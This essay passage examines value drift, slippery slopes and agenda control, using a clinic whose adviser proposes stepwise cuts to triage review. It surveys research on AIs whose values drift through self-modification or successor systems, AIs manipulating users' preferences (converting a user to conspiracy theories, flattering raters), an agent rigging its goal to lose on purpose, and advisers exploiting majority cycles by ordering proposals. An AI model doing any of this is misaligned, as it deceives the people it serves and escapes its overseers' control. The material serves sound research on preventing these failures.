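The next setting is always one step away, so the staff value it at 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 whatever their current setting, and they accept all 20 changes. But at setting 0, they would have valued setting 20 at 20 − 40 = −20.

| Where the staff are | Setting they like best | Value they give setting 0 | Value they give setting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 10 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
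| 10 | 15 | −20 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 | −37.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | −60 | 0 |

The setting the staff like best stays five steps ahead of them until they near the end, so they never settle at it. The squared term penalizes any large departure from normal, so going back looks bad too. At setting 5 they dislike both ends of the scale equally, and after that they prefer 20 to 0.

Staff can accept many changes even if they adapt only partly. If their idea of normal moves half as far as the setting does, so that staff at setting 10 treat 5 as normal, they will accept changes up to setting 9 instead of stopping at 5. If it moves four-fifths as far, they will accept all 20 changes.

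*Value drift* is a change in the standard that new knowledge does not explain and that someone holding the earlier standard would not endorse. The test uses an imagined person who still holds the earlier standard but knows everything the later overseers know. The standard has drifted if this person would rank the options differently from the overseers and would not endorse the change even after hearing their reasons for it.

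For example, suppose an audit finds that reduced review does only half the harm that the clinic assumed. With the new figures, setting k is worth k − k²/20 by the initial standard, so the best setting rises from 5 to 10. Staff who move to setting 10 because of the audit have learned something about triage, but they have drifted if they move there because 75 per cent review has come to feel normal.

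### Small changes that compound

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this drift with a story about Gandhi. He refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer at once, even for a million dollars. A series of weaker pills would still turn him into one, because each pill weakens his reluctance to kill and so makes him readier to take the next. A fixed line helps only if the original Gandhi can bind his later selves to it, since each of them would like to draw a new one.

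Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble this story when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests that the Catholic Church may worry that giving up one tradition could make people lose respect for tradition and want to give up more.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies the idea to an AI that rewrites itself. The first version is confident that it will still obey a constraint if it keeps at least 95 per cent of its commitment to it. The second version reasons the same way about its weaker commitment, which can leave 90.25 per cent of the original. If each version keeps only the minimum, 0.95ⁿ remains after n rounds. That is less than half after 14 rounds and about 36 per cent after 20, although every round passed the same test.

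The effects of value drift may not show until many versions later. In one of the post's examples, an AI gradually gives intelligence more weight when it considers what sets humans apart from other species. Nobody notices the change while humans are the most intelligent species around. It shows only when more intelligent aliens invade and the AI sides with them.

A commenter replied that almost any AI would try to avoid value drift, since its present goals give it a reason to preserve them. That is a good reason to expect an AI to resist drift it can foresee. The post's author answered that an AI of roughly human ability might mistakenly think a small adjustment was safe.

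An AI's values could also drift if it builds successors rather than rewriting itself. *Value drift threat models* describes a hypothetical series of AIs, each with a slightly different idea of what caring about humans means. Traits such as power-seeking are likely to persist from one AI to the next because they are useful almost anywhere. Once the AIs are powerful enough, no outside pressure reliably keeps them caring about people.

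### From altruism to the destruction of life

Gandhi can at least see that each pill makes him worse. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a chain in which each step looks like moral progress. He was criticising coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong imagines seven versions of himself, each of whom chooses the values of the next:

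1. The first wants to be more altruistic and to care more about other people.
2. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. The third sees no reason to put humans above animals, so he decides to value all sentient creatures equally.
4. The fourth finds sentience badly defined and extends his concern to all living things.
5. The fifth cannot separate living from non-living things, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
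6. The sixth finds that anything can be beautiful to the right observer, so he makes himself value everything.
7. The seventh is distressed that animals destroy each other, and valuable rocks too. He sets out to destroy all life and preserve whatever remains.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. He argues that you might trust the person you want to be to act well without trusting that person to choose well who to become next. He doesn't count the seventh version's descent from him in its favor, because torture could also make him accept any values at all.

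Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would show this sequence to the AI as an example of what not to do. He then imagined the AI asking him to name the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Other commenters disagreed about which step that was. One chose the first, arguing that getting the early steps right without knowing what you were doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. A third joked that Yudkowsky could ask the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and that the AI would then ask for a rule for which ways of making him cleverer were safe.

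Several of the steps rely on a bad inference, that things matter equally because there is no sharp line between them. This is the mistake in the paradox of the heap. Yudkowsky's proposal is supposed to gradually make people better reasoners, so they might well notice the mistake. But better reasoning would not help Gandhi or the clinic's staff, who reason correctly at every step.

One commenter proposed two repairs. In the first, the AI treats a change of values like any other action and uses the person's present values to judge both the change and all the later changes it will lead to. Staff at setting 0 who expected all the later changes to follow would then score the first change at −20, not 0.9, and refuse it. As the commenter recognized, the drawback is that a profoundly racist person would never accept a version of himself without the racism, however much that version knew.

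The second repair is to let the AI extrapolate a person's values by only two or three links. How well this works depends on the length of each link. Three single steps take the clinic to setting 3, which scores 2.1 by the initial standard. But if each link takes the staff to the setting they then like best, three links take them to setting 15, which scores −7.5 by that same standard. The commenter would also let the extrapolated self change the number of links later, so the limit could drift too.

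### When an AI can change what its user wants

Armstrong's versions choose their own successors. An AI adviser could instead change someone else's values, perhaps simply because the new values are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility.

The usual model of an AI's choices contains states of the world, actions, the chance of each action leading to each state, and one reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user judges events. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ comes with its own reward function. The AI still maximises a sum of rewards over time,

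Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is the AI's action. But now somebody has to decide which θ to use.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would initially score this at −100, but the first round would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further round at 100. If the AI scores each round by Bob's opinion at the time, the running total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him.

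The paper proves a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions, where a change from the first to the second cannot be reversed. If the user's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, an AI that maximises reward in this way and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Short-sighted planning does not solve the problem, because an AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later.

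An AI that goes by Bob's initial opinion avoids the conversion, but if he was a conspiracy theorist to begin with, it will keep him one. In another example, from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean to serve such a user well:

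| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The AI gains by making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | The AI may win approval by any means |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Early mistakes become permanent, and the later user may be miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help users to improve on that, and may still push the poet into poetry |
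| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, as long as the AI leaves its natural development alone | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's right now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and still serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the values, and the AI may still lead users away from them |
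| ParetoUD | Every judgement the user could come to have | The AI may have to do nothing |

The paper compares recommender systems that learn from clicks to the first of these. It compares the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and flattery can improve the rating.

ParetoUD, the most cautious notion, allows the AI to act only if every reward function the user could come to have rates the result at least as high as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative scores higher on one of those reward functions without scoring lower on another. The clinic could use such a rule. Setting 5 would pass because every standard its staff might adopt rates it above setting 0, but setting 20 would fail because staff at settings 0 to 4 all rate it below setting 0. In Bob's case the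 two reward functions disagree about everything, so the AI can only leave him alone.

The paper gives a reason to doubt that a ninth notion could avoid such drawbacks, which is that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose Bob dreads exercise until his AI gets him running, after which he loves it. The scores could be exactly those of the conspiracy example, so a formula that uses only the scores would have to treat the two cases alike, although most people would judge them very differently.

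Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. One limit caps how far the AI may shift what the person wants or believes. Another requires that the person, at the end, endorse the whole course of events. At the clinic, the endorsement requirement would achieve nothing, because staff at setting 20 are content with how they got there, so any protection would have to come from the cap.

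A third limit looks more useful. It restricts conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Staff who have got used to light review may still believe that patients' safety comes before savings, and under this limit the conflict between that habit and that belief would count against the adviser.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the user handed a moral judgement over to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and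 said the words weren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone's values over months, but their results suggest that approval at the time is a poor sign that a change is harmless.

### Telling drift from learning

An AI that never changed anyone's values would also do damage. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To follow this advice, overseers need a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

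An obvious sign of learning is that new facts explain the change. This test works well for the clinic's audit, but less well when the adviser chooses the facts. One of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that hearing a hundred heart-warming stories might make her care more about other people, and that a hundred stories about people treating each other badly might make her care less. An adviser might therefore be able to shift her values in either direction by telling only true stories.

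Some legitimate changes in values also involve no new facts. People notice that two of their values conflict and revise one of them, or they find out what they think by making a series of decisions. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a gradual shift in someone's moral judgements might mean that she has stopped weighing all the information, or that her preferences are taking shape. An AI should follow the second kind of shift but might want to ignore the first, and it may not be able to tell them apart from her answers alone.

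Another possible test is whether the earlier self would endorse the change after a full explanation. Gandhi's change fails this test, as it should, because no explanation would lead the original Gandhi to accept murder. The drift among the clinic's staff also fails it.

But a child might also fail it. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, call this "the problem of growing up", and look for a safe solution. Another commenter replied that adults often do dull things, such as looking after their money, to protect what they enjoyed as children. A child who understood this might accept that part of growing up, but a seven-year-old seems less likely to endorse losing interest in most of her games.

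Prejudiced people raise a more serious problem, since they could veto their own reform. Many prejudices rest on false beliefs, and an earlier self who learned the truth might accept the change. One commenter describes an 18th-century man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next, and opposes rights for women because of false beliefs about the world. But someone could know all the facts and still prefer to keep his prejudice. The commenter who proposed settling such cases by a simulated debate between the first and last selves accepted that the prejudice would then stand. The resulting harm would be serious and would fall mostly on other people.

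The endorsement test can also pass changes it should stop. Suppose the adviser repeats the same argument to a tired manager 40 times until she gives in. If "full explanation" means arguing until someone agrees, her earlier self would give in too. A commenter asked whether the simulated debate would allow hypnosis, which the last self might consider an ethical way to communicate. The proposer ruled out anything that either side would consider brainwashing if that side knew all the facts. Another commenter objected that this must mean all the morally relevant facts, and that an AI able to pick those out would hardly need the test.

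A third mark is that the result does not depend on the order of the steps. The audit moves the best setting to 10 whether staff read it before the first change or after the fifth. But staff whose standards drift accept setting 20 when it is proposed in 20 steps and reject it when it is proposed in one.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop a related idea with the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking offers an easier route to reward. The child's question could work in three ways:

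- The parents agree with each other, so asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot affect. The paper calls this process *uninfluenceable*.
- The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and the child knows it. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the answer. This process is *riggable*.
- Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The child cannot improve the odds of hearing "banker", so the process is *unriggable*, but the answer may still depend on whom the child asks.

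In an unriggable process, nothing the learner does changes the values it can expect to end up with. This suggests that overseers could check whether they can predict which way their standard will move. If the clinic's staff expected an audit to find less harm than they had estimated, they would already have lowered their estimate. But they can predict that a year at 75 per cent review will make that level feel normal, whatever happens to the patients.

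Passing this check is not enough, however. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that tries to win its game. A coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to swap its goal but not its side, so that it tries to make its opponent win. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

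Order also matters in honest teaching, since few people could follow algebra before arithmetic, so a fair test compares people who have completed all the steps. If they understand everything and still reach different conclusions depending on where they began, the order probably influenced them. The tired manager's colleagues could give her a week off and then have someone other than the adviser present the arguments to her once, in a different order. If she returns to her old view, she had been worn down.

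None of the three marks is sufficient alone, and the child's case shows that a good change may lack at least one. They are most useful when they agree. The clinic's drift fails all three, so the staff can recognise it without a complete theory of moral learning.

### Whether the first standard has any right to rule

The definition of value drift gives the earlier standard a special role, which may not be justified. The staff at setting 0 happened to come first. If the adviser had arrived when the clinic was already at setting 10, the first standard would have been that of staff who see no loss in moving to 20. Full review presumably also resulted from earlier changes, and previous staff might have thought it excessive.

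The history of slavery strengthens the objection. Most people today find slavery abhorrent and regard the change from earlier opinion as progress, although many slave-owners would not have endorsed it. *Value drift threat models* uses this example to warn that an AI might notice its values drifting and call the drift correct moral reasoning. But people who rightly came to reject slavery also described their change of view that way. If people had always kept to earlier standards, much moral progress would have been impossible.

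The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker gives the objection a formal basis in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He defines an improvement sequence as a series of states in which each is better than the one before it, judged by the preferences that the earlier state produced. Someone who lives in state A may prefer it to B, but prefer B after getting used to it. He suggests that B is, in a certain sense, better than A if a series of small improvements leads from A to B and no such series leads back.

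He calls preferences adaptive if people who prefer a new state before they are used to it still prefer it afterwards. He proves that improvement sequences never run in a circle when preferences are adaptive and some further assumptions hold, such as that people always want more of every good. Such a sequence can then count as progress, even if the person would at first have rejected the final state.

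The clinic's drifting staff have adaptive preferences in this sense. They approve every step up and would not approve a step back from any setting. By von Weizsäcker's test, setting 20 is therefore better than setting 0, and the figure of −20 is only the opinion of people who had not got used to setting 20.

This is a serious challenge, but his theory is about people whose preferences depend on what they have consumed. If someone moves to Paris and comes to love it, there may be nobody else to consult. The clinic's staff, however, are judging on behalf of patients. The harm term in the initial formula represents triage errors, and a missed stroke is as bad for the patient at setting 20 as at setting 1. When staff start to measure harm relative to a new normal, they stop counting errors that still happen. The initial standard is better here because it counts those errors, and it would be better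 even if it had come second.

The same argument explains why abolishing slavery was progress. The later standard covered people whose suffering the earlier one left out. In both cases, one standard covers more of the people affected, and that matters more than which standard came first.

The last standard has no more authority than the earlier ones just because it comes last, and it may have less. Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories is poor evidence that he should have them, because the AI produced that enthusiasm. The staff's standard at setting 0 may be mistaken, but it is the only one in the chain that the adviser did not help shape.

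Some disagreements between a person's earlier and later values involve no neglected victim or manipulative adviser. The reluctant poet, for example, harms nobody else, but his earlier and later selves disagree about his life. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such cases have a definitive best answer. They are somewhat reassured that people help friends whose values are changing, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

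Even a good first standard can become hard to apply. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit poorly in situations the AI itself creates. When millions of people write with AI, for example, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question, and nobody considered it when they defined what "honesty" required. The clinic's formula measures the share of decisions that staff review. If a later system let patients challenge decisions directly, that share would no longer reflect what the staff had cared about.

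The objection therefore shows that the first standard shouldn't have a permanent veto, which would preserve its errors along with its insights. But later overseers must still give the people they act for a reason when they depart from it, and being used to the change isn't enough. Staff at setting 10 have such a reason if they can point to the audit.

A group's standard can change even when no member's values do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which extends the problem from single users to whole populations, lists generational change as one way values shift. Staff who join the clinic at setting 10 have never worked with full review. If they replace the original staff one by one, the clinic's standard will drift, and asking employees whether their views have changed will not reveal it.

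## Majority votes and the power of whoever orders the proposals

Even a group whose members never leave or change their minds can vote its way to something that all of them like less than what they had. Suppose the clinic can afford only one of four services:

- x: a night phone line to a nurse, with an interpreter
- w: the same line without the interpreter
- y: home visits
- z: an evening clinic

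Doctors, nurses and managers have one vote each, and each group's preferences are transitive:

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | x | w | y | z |
| Nurses | y | z | x | w |
| Managers | z | x | w | y |

The clinic starts with x, and the adviser makes three proposals:

1. Replace x with z. Nurses and managers vote for it.
2. Replace z with y. Doctors and nurses vote for it.
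3. Replace y with w. Doctors and managers vote for it.

All three pass by two votes to one, and each group is on the winning side twice. The clinic ends up with its old phone line minus the interpreter, which all three groups like less than x.

Each group ranks the services consistently, but majority votes favor z over x, y over z, and x over y, which is called a *majority cycle*. Nobody has misjudged any of the services, so better information about them would not have stopped the chain.

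### How far a chain of votes can go

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such chains can lead almost anywhere. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out the conditions:

- Policies differ in at least two dimensions.
- Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it.
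- There is no majority winner, meaning that every policy loses to some other policy.
- People vote sincerely, for whichever of the two options in front of them they like better.

Someone who chooses the proposals and knows everyone's preferences can then lead the group from any policy to any other. The third condition almost always holds when there are two or more dimensions.

Suppose the clinic can now offer both a phone line and home visits, and has to decide how many hours a week to run each. Doctors want 20 hours of each. Nurses want 30 hours of the phone line and 20 of visits, and managers want the reverse.

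| Vote | Phone line (hours) | Home visits (hours) | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23 | 23 | – |
| 1 | 26 | 26 | Nurses and managers |
| 2 | 26 | 15 | Doctors and nurses |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | Doctors and managers |
| 4 | 34 | 34 | Nurses and managers |

To find each proposal, the adviser plots the policies on a graph and draws a straight line through two groups' ideals. The mirror image of the current policy across that line is as far from each ideal as the current policy is, so any point between the current policy and its mirror image is closer to both ideals. After four votes, the clinic runs more hours of each service than anyone wanted, and every group is further from its ideal than at the start. Three more votes could take the clinic to 42 hours of each service.

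McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

The votes in this example swing wildly, which Feld and colleagues show is typical of chains that lead away from the middle of opinion. They measure this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. A single vote can move policy away from the centre of this circle by at most twice its radius, which is about 5.9 hours here. In larger groups, they expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of opinion, so a parliament should be harder to lead to an extreme than a committee of three.

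A cap on the size of each change makes it harder still. In their numerical example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may move policy by more than 6. The cap reduces the possible outward movement to less than a third of its uncapped size at a distance of 10 from the centre, and to a tenth at a distance of 30. Although small steps can hide losses from a single overseer, they hinder an adviser exploiting a majority cycle.

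### Voters who look ahead

Suppose the adviser wants to cut costs, and w is the cheapest of the four services, followed by y, z and x. If the adviser has to publish its list of proposals before the voting starts, voters who look ahead will never end up with w. According to the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, the adviser can then get only an option that beats x, or one that beats something that beats x. This rules out any option that everyone likes less than x.

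The adviser can still get y adopted by proposing y first and z second. A majority prefers x to y, but if they reject y, z will beat x in the next vote. They prefer y to z, so they accept y.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that this protection disappears if the adviser can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. Suppose there are three rounds and everyone looks ahead:

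- In the last round, the adviser proposes whichever option it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current one. It would therefore move the clinic from x to z, from z to y, or from y to w.
- With two rounds left, the same reasoning shows that x would lead to y, and z would lead to w.
- In the first round, the clinic has x and the adviser proposes z. Accepting leads to w, and refusing leads to y. Doctors and managers prefer w to y, so they accept.

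The doctors vote for the evening clinic, which they like least, because they know it won't last. The group ends up with w even though everyone foresaw this outcome.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the person who sets the agenda always gets their favourite option if every other option has an alternative that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more dimensions and voters prefer whichever policy is closest to their ideal. An adviser who sets the agenda doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can propose in each round the change it likes best among those that would pass if that vote were the last.

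A deadline helps the adviser because it makes the last proposal a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the proposals could go on until the adviser stopped or lost a vote, the clinic would end up with z, because a majority would refuse to replace z with y, knowing that w would follow. Overseers have a reason to ask for a last proposal because of money pumps, but a voting group that asks for one should also insist that the adviser fix the whole list in advance.

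Even that may not be enough, because *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that agendas influence strategic voters more when the agenda-setter can use every type of agenda that parliaments commonly allow.

Doctors and managers could save the interpreter by agreeing to vote down every proposal. The managers would then have to vote against z, their favourite, so the agreement works only if they are resolute or something binds them to it. Ali and colleagues leave open how much such voting blocs would help.

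### Voting rules as a defence

Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last. Under this rule, the final vote would be between w and the status quo, x, and w would lose unanimously. The rule guarantees that a majority prefers the result to the starting point, but only if no further votes follow. If z wins and the adviser can start a new series from there, the chain can continue.

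Requiring a larger majority may only slow the adviser down, especially an adviser that can add money or favours to its proposals. Ali and colleagues study choices about dividing benefits, where the agenda-setter can take from members whose votes it doesn't need and share some of what it takes among the rest. On a board of nine, three rounds are enough for the agenda-setter to get everything it wants if a proposal needs five or six votes, and nine rounds are enough if it needs eight. The result does not apply if someone has a veto. At the clinic, requiring unanimity would have stopped all three proposals, but it would also let any one group block a change that the others badly want.

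Majority votes can't cycle if the options lie along a single line and everyone has single-peaked preferences. Suppose the clinic is voting only on how much to cut review in triage, and doctors like setting 3 best, nurses setting 5 and managers setting 12. Setting 5 beats every other setting, so the adviser cannot move the staff past it. An adviser that wanted setting 12 would do better to bundle triage with other issues, even issues already settled the way it wanted.

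Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one dimension at a time, which prevents such bundling. If the clinic voted separately on hours for the phone line and for home visits, it would settle on 20 of each and stay there, even though nurses and managers both prefer the 23 hours of each that they started with.

Feld and Grofman describe another source of stability. If people refuse to consider proposals that differ only slightly from the current policy, some options near the middle of opinion become unbeatable even when there is no majority winner.

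Majority cycles seem to be very rare in real elections, but that is less reassuring about an AI adviser than about ordinary voting. Nobody chooses the candidates in an election to create a cycle, whereas an adviser could search for options that create one.

### When the first step changes the next vote

Volokh explains how accepting one policy can create a majority for another without changing anyone's values. In his example, a city is considering street cameras. 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. But 30 per cent of each group that wants cameras think they cost too much.

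| Proposal | Share of voters in favour |
|---|---|
| Install cameras with face recognition and archives | 42% |
| Install plain cameras | 56% |
| Add face recognition and archives once the cameras are up | 60% |

The city would reject full surveillance if it were proposed in one step, but it passes in two, because those who objected only to the cost have no reason to object once the city has paid for the cameras. The people who wanted plain cameras and voted for them have helped bring about the outcome they like least. The city also cannot return to where it started, because removing the cameras would not recover the money.

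Besides costs, a middle position can be unstable because some voters like it less than either extreme. Volokh imagines voters who think that a ban on marijuana is slightly unwise but that an unenforced ban is worse, since it teaches contempt for the law. They oppose a ban, but once there is one they vote to enforce it strictly. With the vote shares he assumes, a strict ban proposed at the start would get 50 per cent. A lenient ban would get 60 per cent, and so would a later move to strict enforcement, so both steps would pass even if every change needed 55 per cent.

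He advises people who like the first step but fear the second to ask what share of the second step's current opponents will support it once the first is in place. They can also make the second step expensive, for example by buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. The clinic could buy triage software that can't act without a nurse's approval, so ending review would mean paying for a new system.

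A legal limit can serve the same purpose. If the constitution protects gun ownership, people who favour registration but oppose confiscation can vote for registration with less fear that it will lead to confiscation. Volokh also thinks it can be reasonable to distrust a modest proposal if its sponsors are known to want more. Overseers can apply that rule only if they know their adviser's aims.

### When an AI drafts the options

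An agenda-setter who doesn't know how people will vote can't plan a chain like McKelvey's, and Feld and colleagues count this among the practical limits on agenda control. AI mediators could weaken it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of a group's common ground. It works as follows:

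1. Members write down their opinions, and the system drafts a number of candidate statements.
2. It predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
3. Members see the winner and criticise it, and the system drafts and selects revised statements.
4. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In experiments with groups of up to five people, members endorsed an AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators. The AI finds these statements by predicting what people will like. An adviser with other aims could use equally good predictions to find out which proposals would pass, and in what order.

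The Habermas Machine has some protection against this. It compares all the candidates at once, so their order doesn't matter, and the last vote lets members go back to the earlier statement. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people the system's predictions about them, so that they can correct mistakes.

Other designs come closer to proposing policies in real time. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an AI mediator offers simulated lawmakers new statements in each round, adopts one, and uses their feedback to write the next set. The lawmakers have fixed positions and hear about one another's views only through the mediator. People in such a process would find it hard to form the kind of bloc that could save the clinic's interpreter.

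The outcome also depends on what each proposal is compared with. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models agents who compare each AI-written compromise with a fixed status quo, and suggests comparing it with the coalition's current position as a natural extension. At the clinic, comparing every proposal with x would block both y and w, while comparing each one with the service in place at the time would let the whole chain pass.

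Overseers could also take back the power to propose. *Propose or Vote* (2025) presents a procedure that finds the majority winner in a single round of voting, unless majority preferences form a cycle and there is no such winner. The paper's simple model assumes that everyone knows what the members want.

If the clinic's staff ranked all four services at once, any reasonable voting method would reject w, because everyone prefers x to w. The Habermas Machine's method for simulated elections would leave x, y and z tied. But if the adviser left x off the list, w would tie with y and z, and the clinic could still lose its interpreter. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidates representative, and only avoided offering the same statement twice. Overseers who let an AI draft their options should therefore be able to add their own, and should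 always keep the current arrangement on the list.

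## What precommitment costs and where to draw the line

Fully reviewing every list of options won't protect a clinic whose staff no longer want that protection. Once their standard has drifted to setting 10, they like setting 15 best and would vote against going back. If they want to stop at setting 5, they have to arrange it while they still hold their initial standard. A *precommitment* does this by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. It can hold people to a plan they no longer want to follow, but it binds them just as firmly when they have a good reason to change.

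### Ways to bind a later decision

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes people who give extra weight to whatever is close in time, so they abandon today's best plan tomorrow even if nothing unexpected has happened. Someone who foresees this can either precommit or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz himself precommitted by having his annual salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned by being paid sooner.

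He begins his paper with the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus has himself tied up before his ship passes the Sirens. The ropes stop Odysseus from going to the Sirens, and the crew take over the decision about when to release him, since he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. Jon Elster named his 1979 book on precommitment, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, after this episode.

The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, collects dozens of everyday methods. Most of them fit into four groups, each of which the clinic could copy:

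| Form | Everyday example | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | Ask for a hotel room without a television | Buy software that needs a nurse's approval for three decisions in four |
| Attach a penalty | Bet with friends that you won't smoke | Owe another hospital money if review falls below 75 per cent |
| Hand over the decision | Let a guardian control your bank account and car keys | Let an outside board decide on anything past setting 5 |
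| Impose a delay | Require two readings of a bill | Require a second vote six months after the first |

A delay helps prevent hasty decisions, because a passing mood may fade before the delay ends, but it does little against drift, since it gives staff more time to get used to how things are now.

All of these methods need somebody to enforce them. Schelling notes that American law will not enforce a promise people make to themselves, because they could release themselves from it whenever they liked. In the same way, the clinic's board can repeal its own resolution to stop at setting 5. A contract with the nurses who do the reviews would be stronger, because the nurses would lose their work if the clinic broke it.

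The firmness that makes precommitment work also causes its problems. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. People who have given up their driving licences may need to drive in an emergency. Once formal commitments exist, employers and judges may also demand them, so people are coerced into "voluntary" vows. This objection troubles him most.

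The wrong people may also commit first. Staff at setting 10 could sign a ten-year contract for software that allows review of at most half the decisions. Schelling mentions Elster's suggestion that when a person's selves conflict, we should side with the one that plans ahead to restrain the other, since the other usually thinks only about the present episode. That would favour the clinic's initial staff. But Schelling also warns that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. Staff at setting 0 have the same advantage over their successors when they write the rules.

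Strotz thought we need to explain why people don't precommit more often. He suggested that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

### Why a conspicuous line is easier to hold

A stopping line is a compromise that leaves some options open and closes the rest. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a man playing a computer game who means to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem almost harmless, and they will seem just as harmless at 12:10. If he only compares stopping now with stopping ten minutes later, he will always keep playing. He can stop if he instead compares stopping at midnight with playing all night. That comparison is realistic because midnight stands out and no later time does, so if he ignores midnight, he has no reason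 to think he will stop at 12:10.

An obvious line also helps people who can't negotiate with one another. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with one per cent of the population, and 49 per cent atheists who would like to ban them all. If believers allow bans on three faiths they dislike, the atheists outnumber the remaining 48 per cent. Believers can all agree on "no bans on any religion" without discussing it, whereas each faith would draw up a different list of exceptions. Clinic staff have a similar problem because they come and go over the years, and a line that newcomers understand at once is more likely to last.

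Critics object that any such line is arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, discuss a rule that would allow the execution of murderers only if they have an IQ of at least 71. Such a rule stops judges from sliding from case to case, but someone will ask why a person with an IQ of 70 should be treated differently, and the threshold can then move one point at a time, just as judges' decisions would have without the rule. Rizzo and Whitman add that people may defend a line less firmly if they know it is arbitrary.

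This is a good reason to expect pressure to move the line, but it doesn't justify having no line. At the clinic, settings 4, 5 and 6 are worth 2.4, 2.5 and 2.4, so the choice among them hardly matters, but stopping somewhere near there matters a great deal. The staff could also make the line less arbitrary by promising that a nurse will see every patient with chest pain or a possible stroke, since most of the harm comes from giving up review of hard cases. Anyone who wanted to relax that rule would have to explain which of these patients can do without a nurse.

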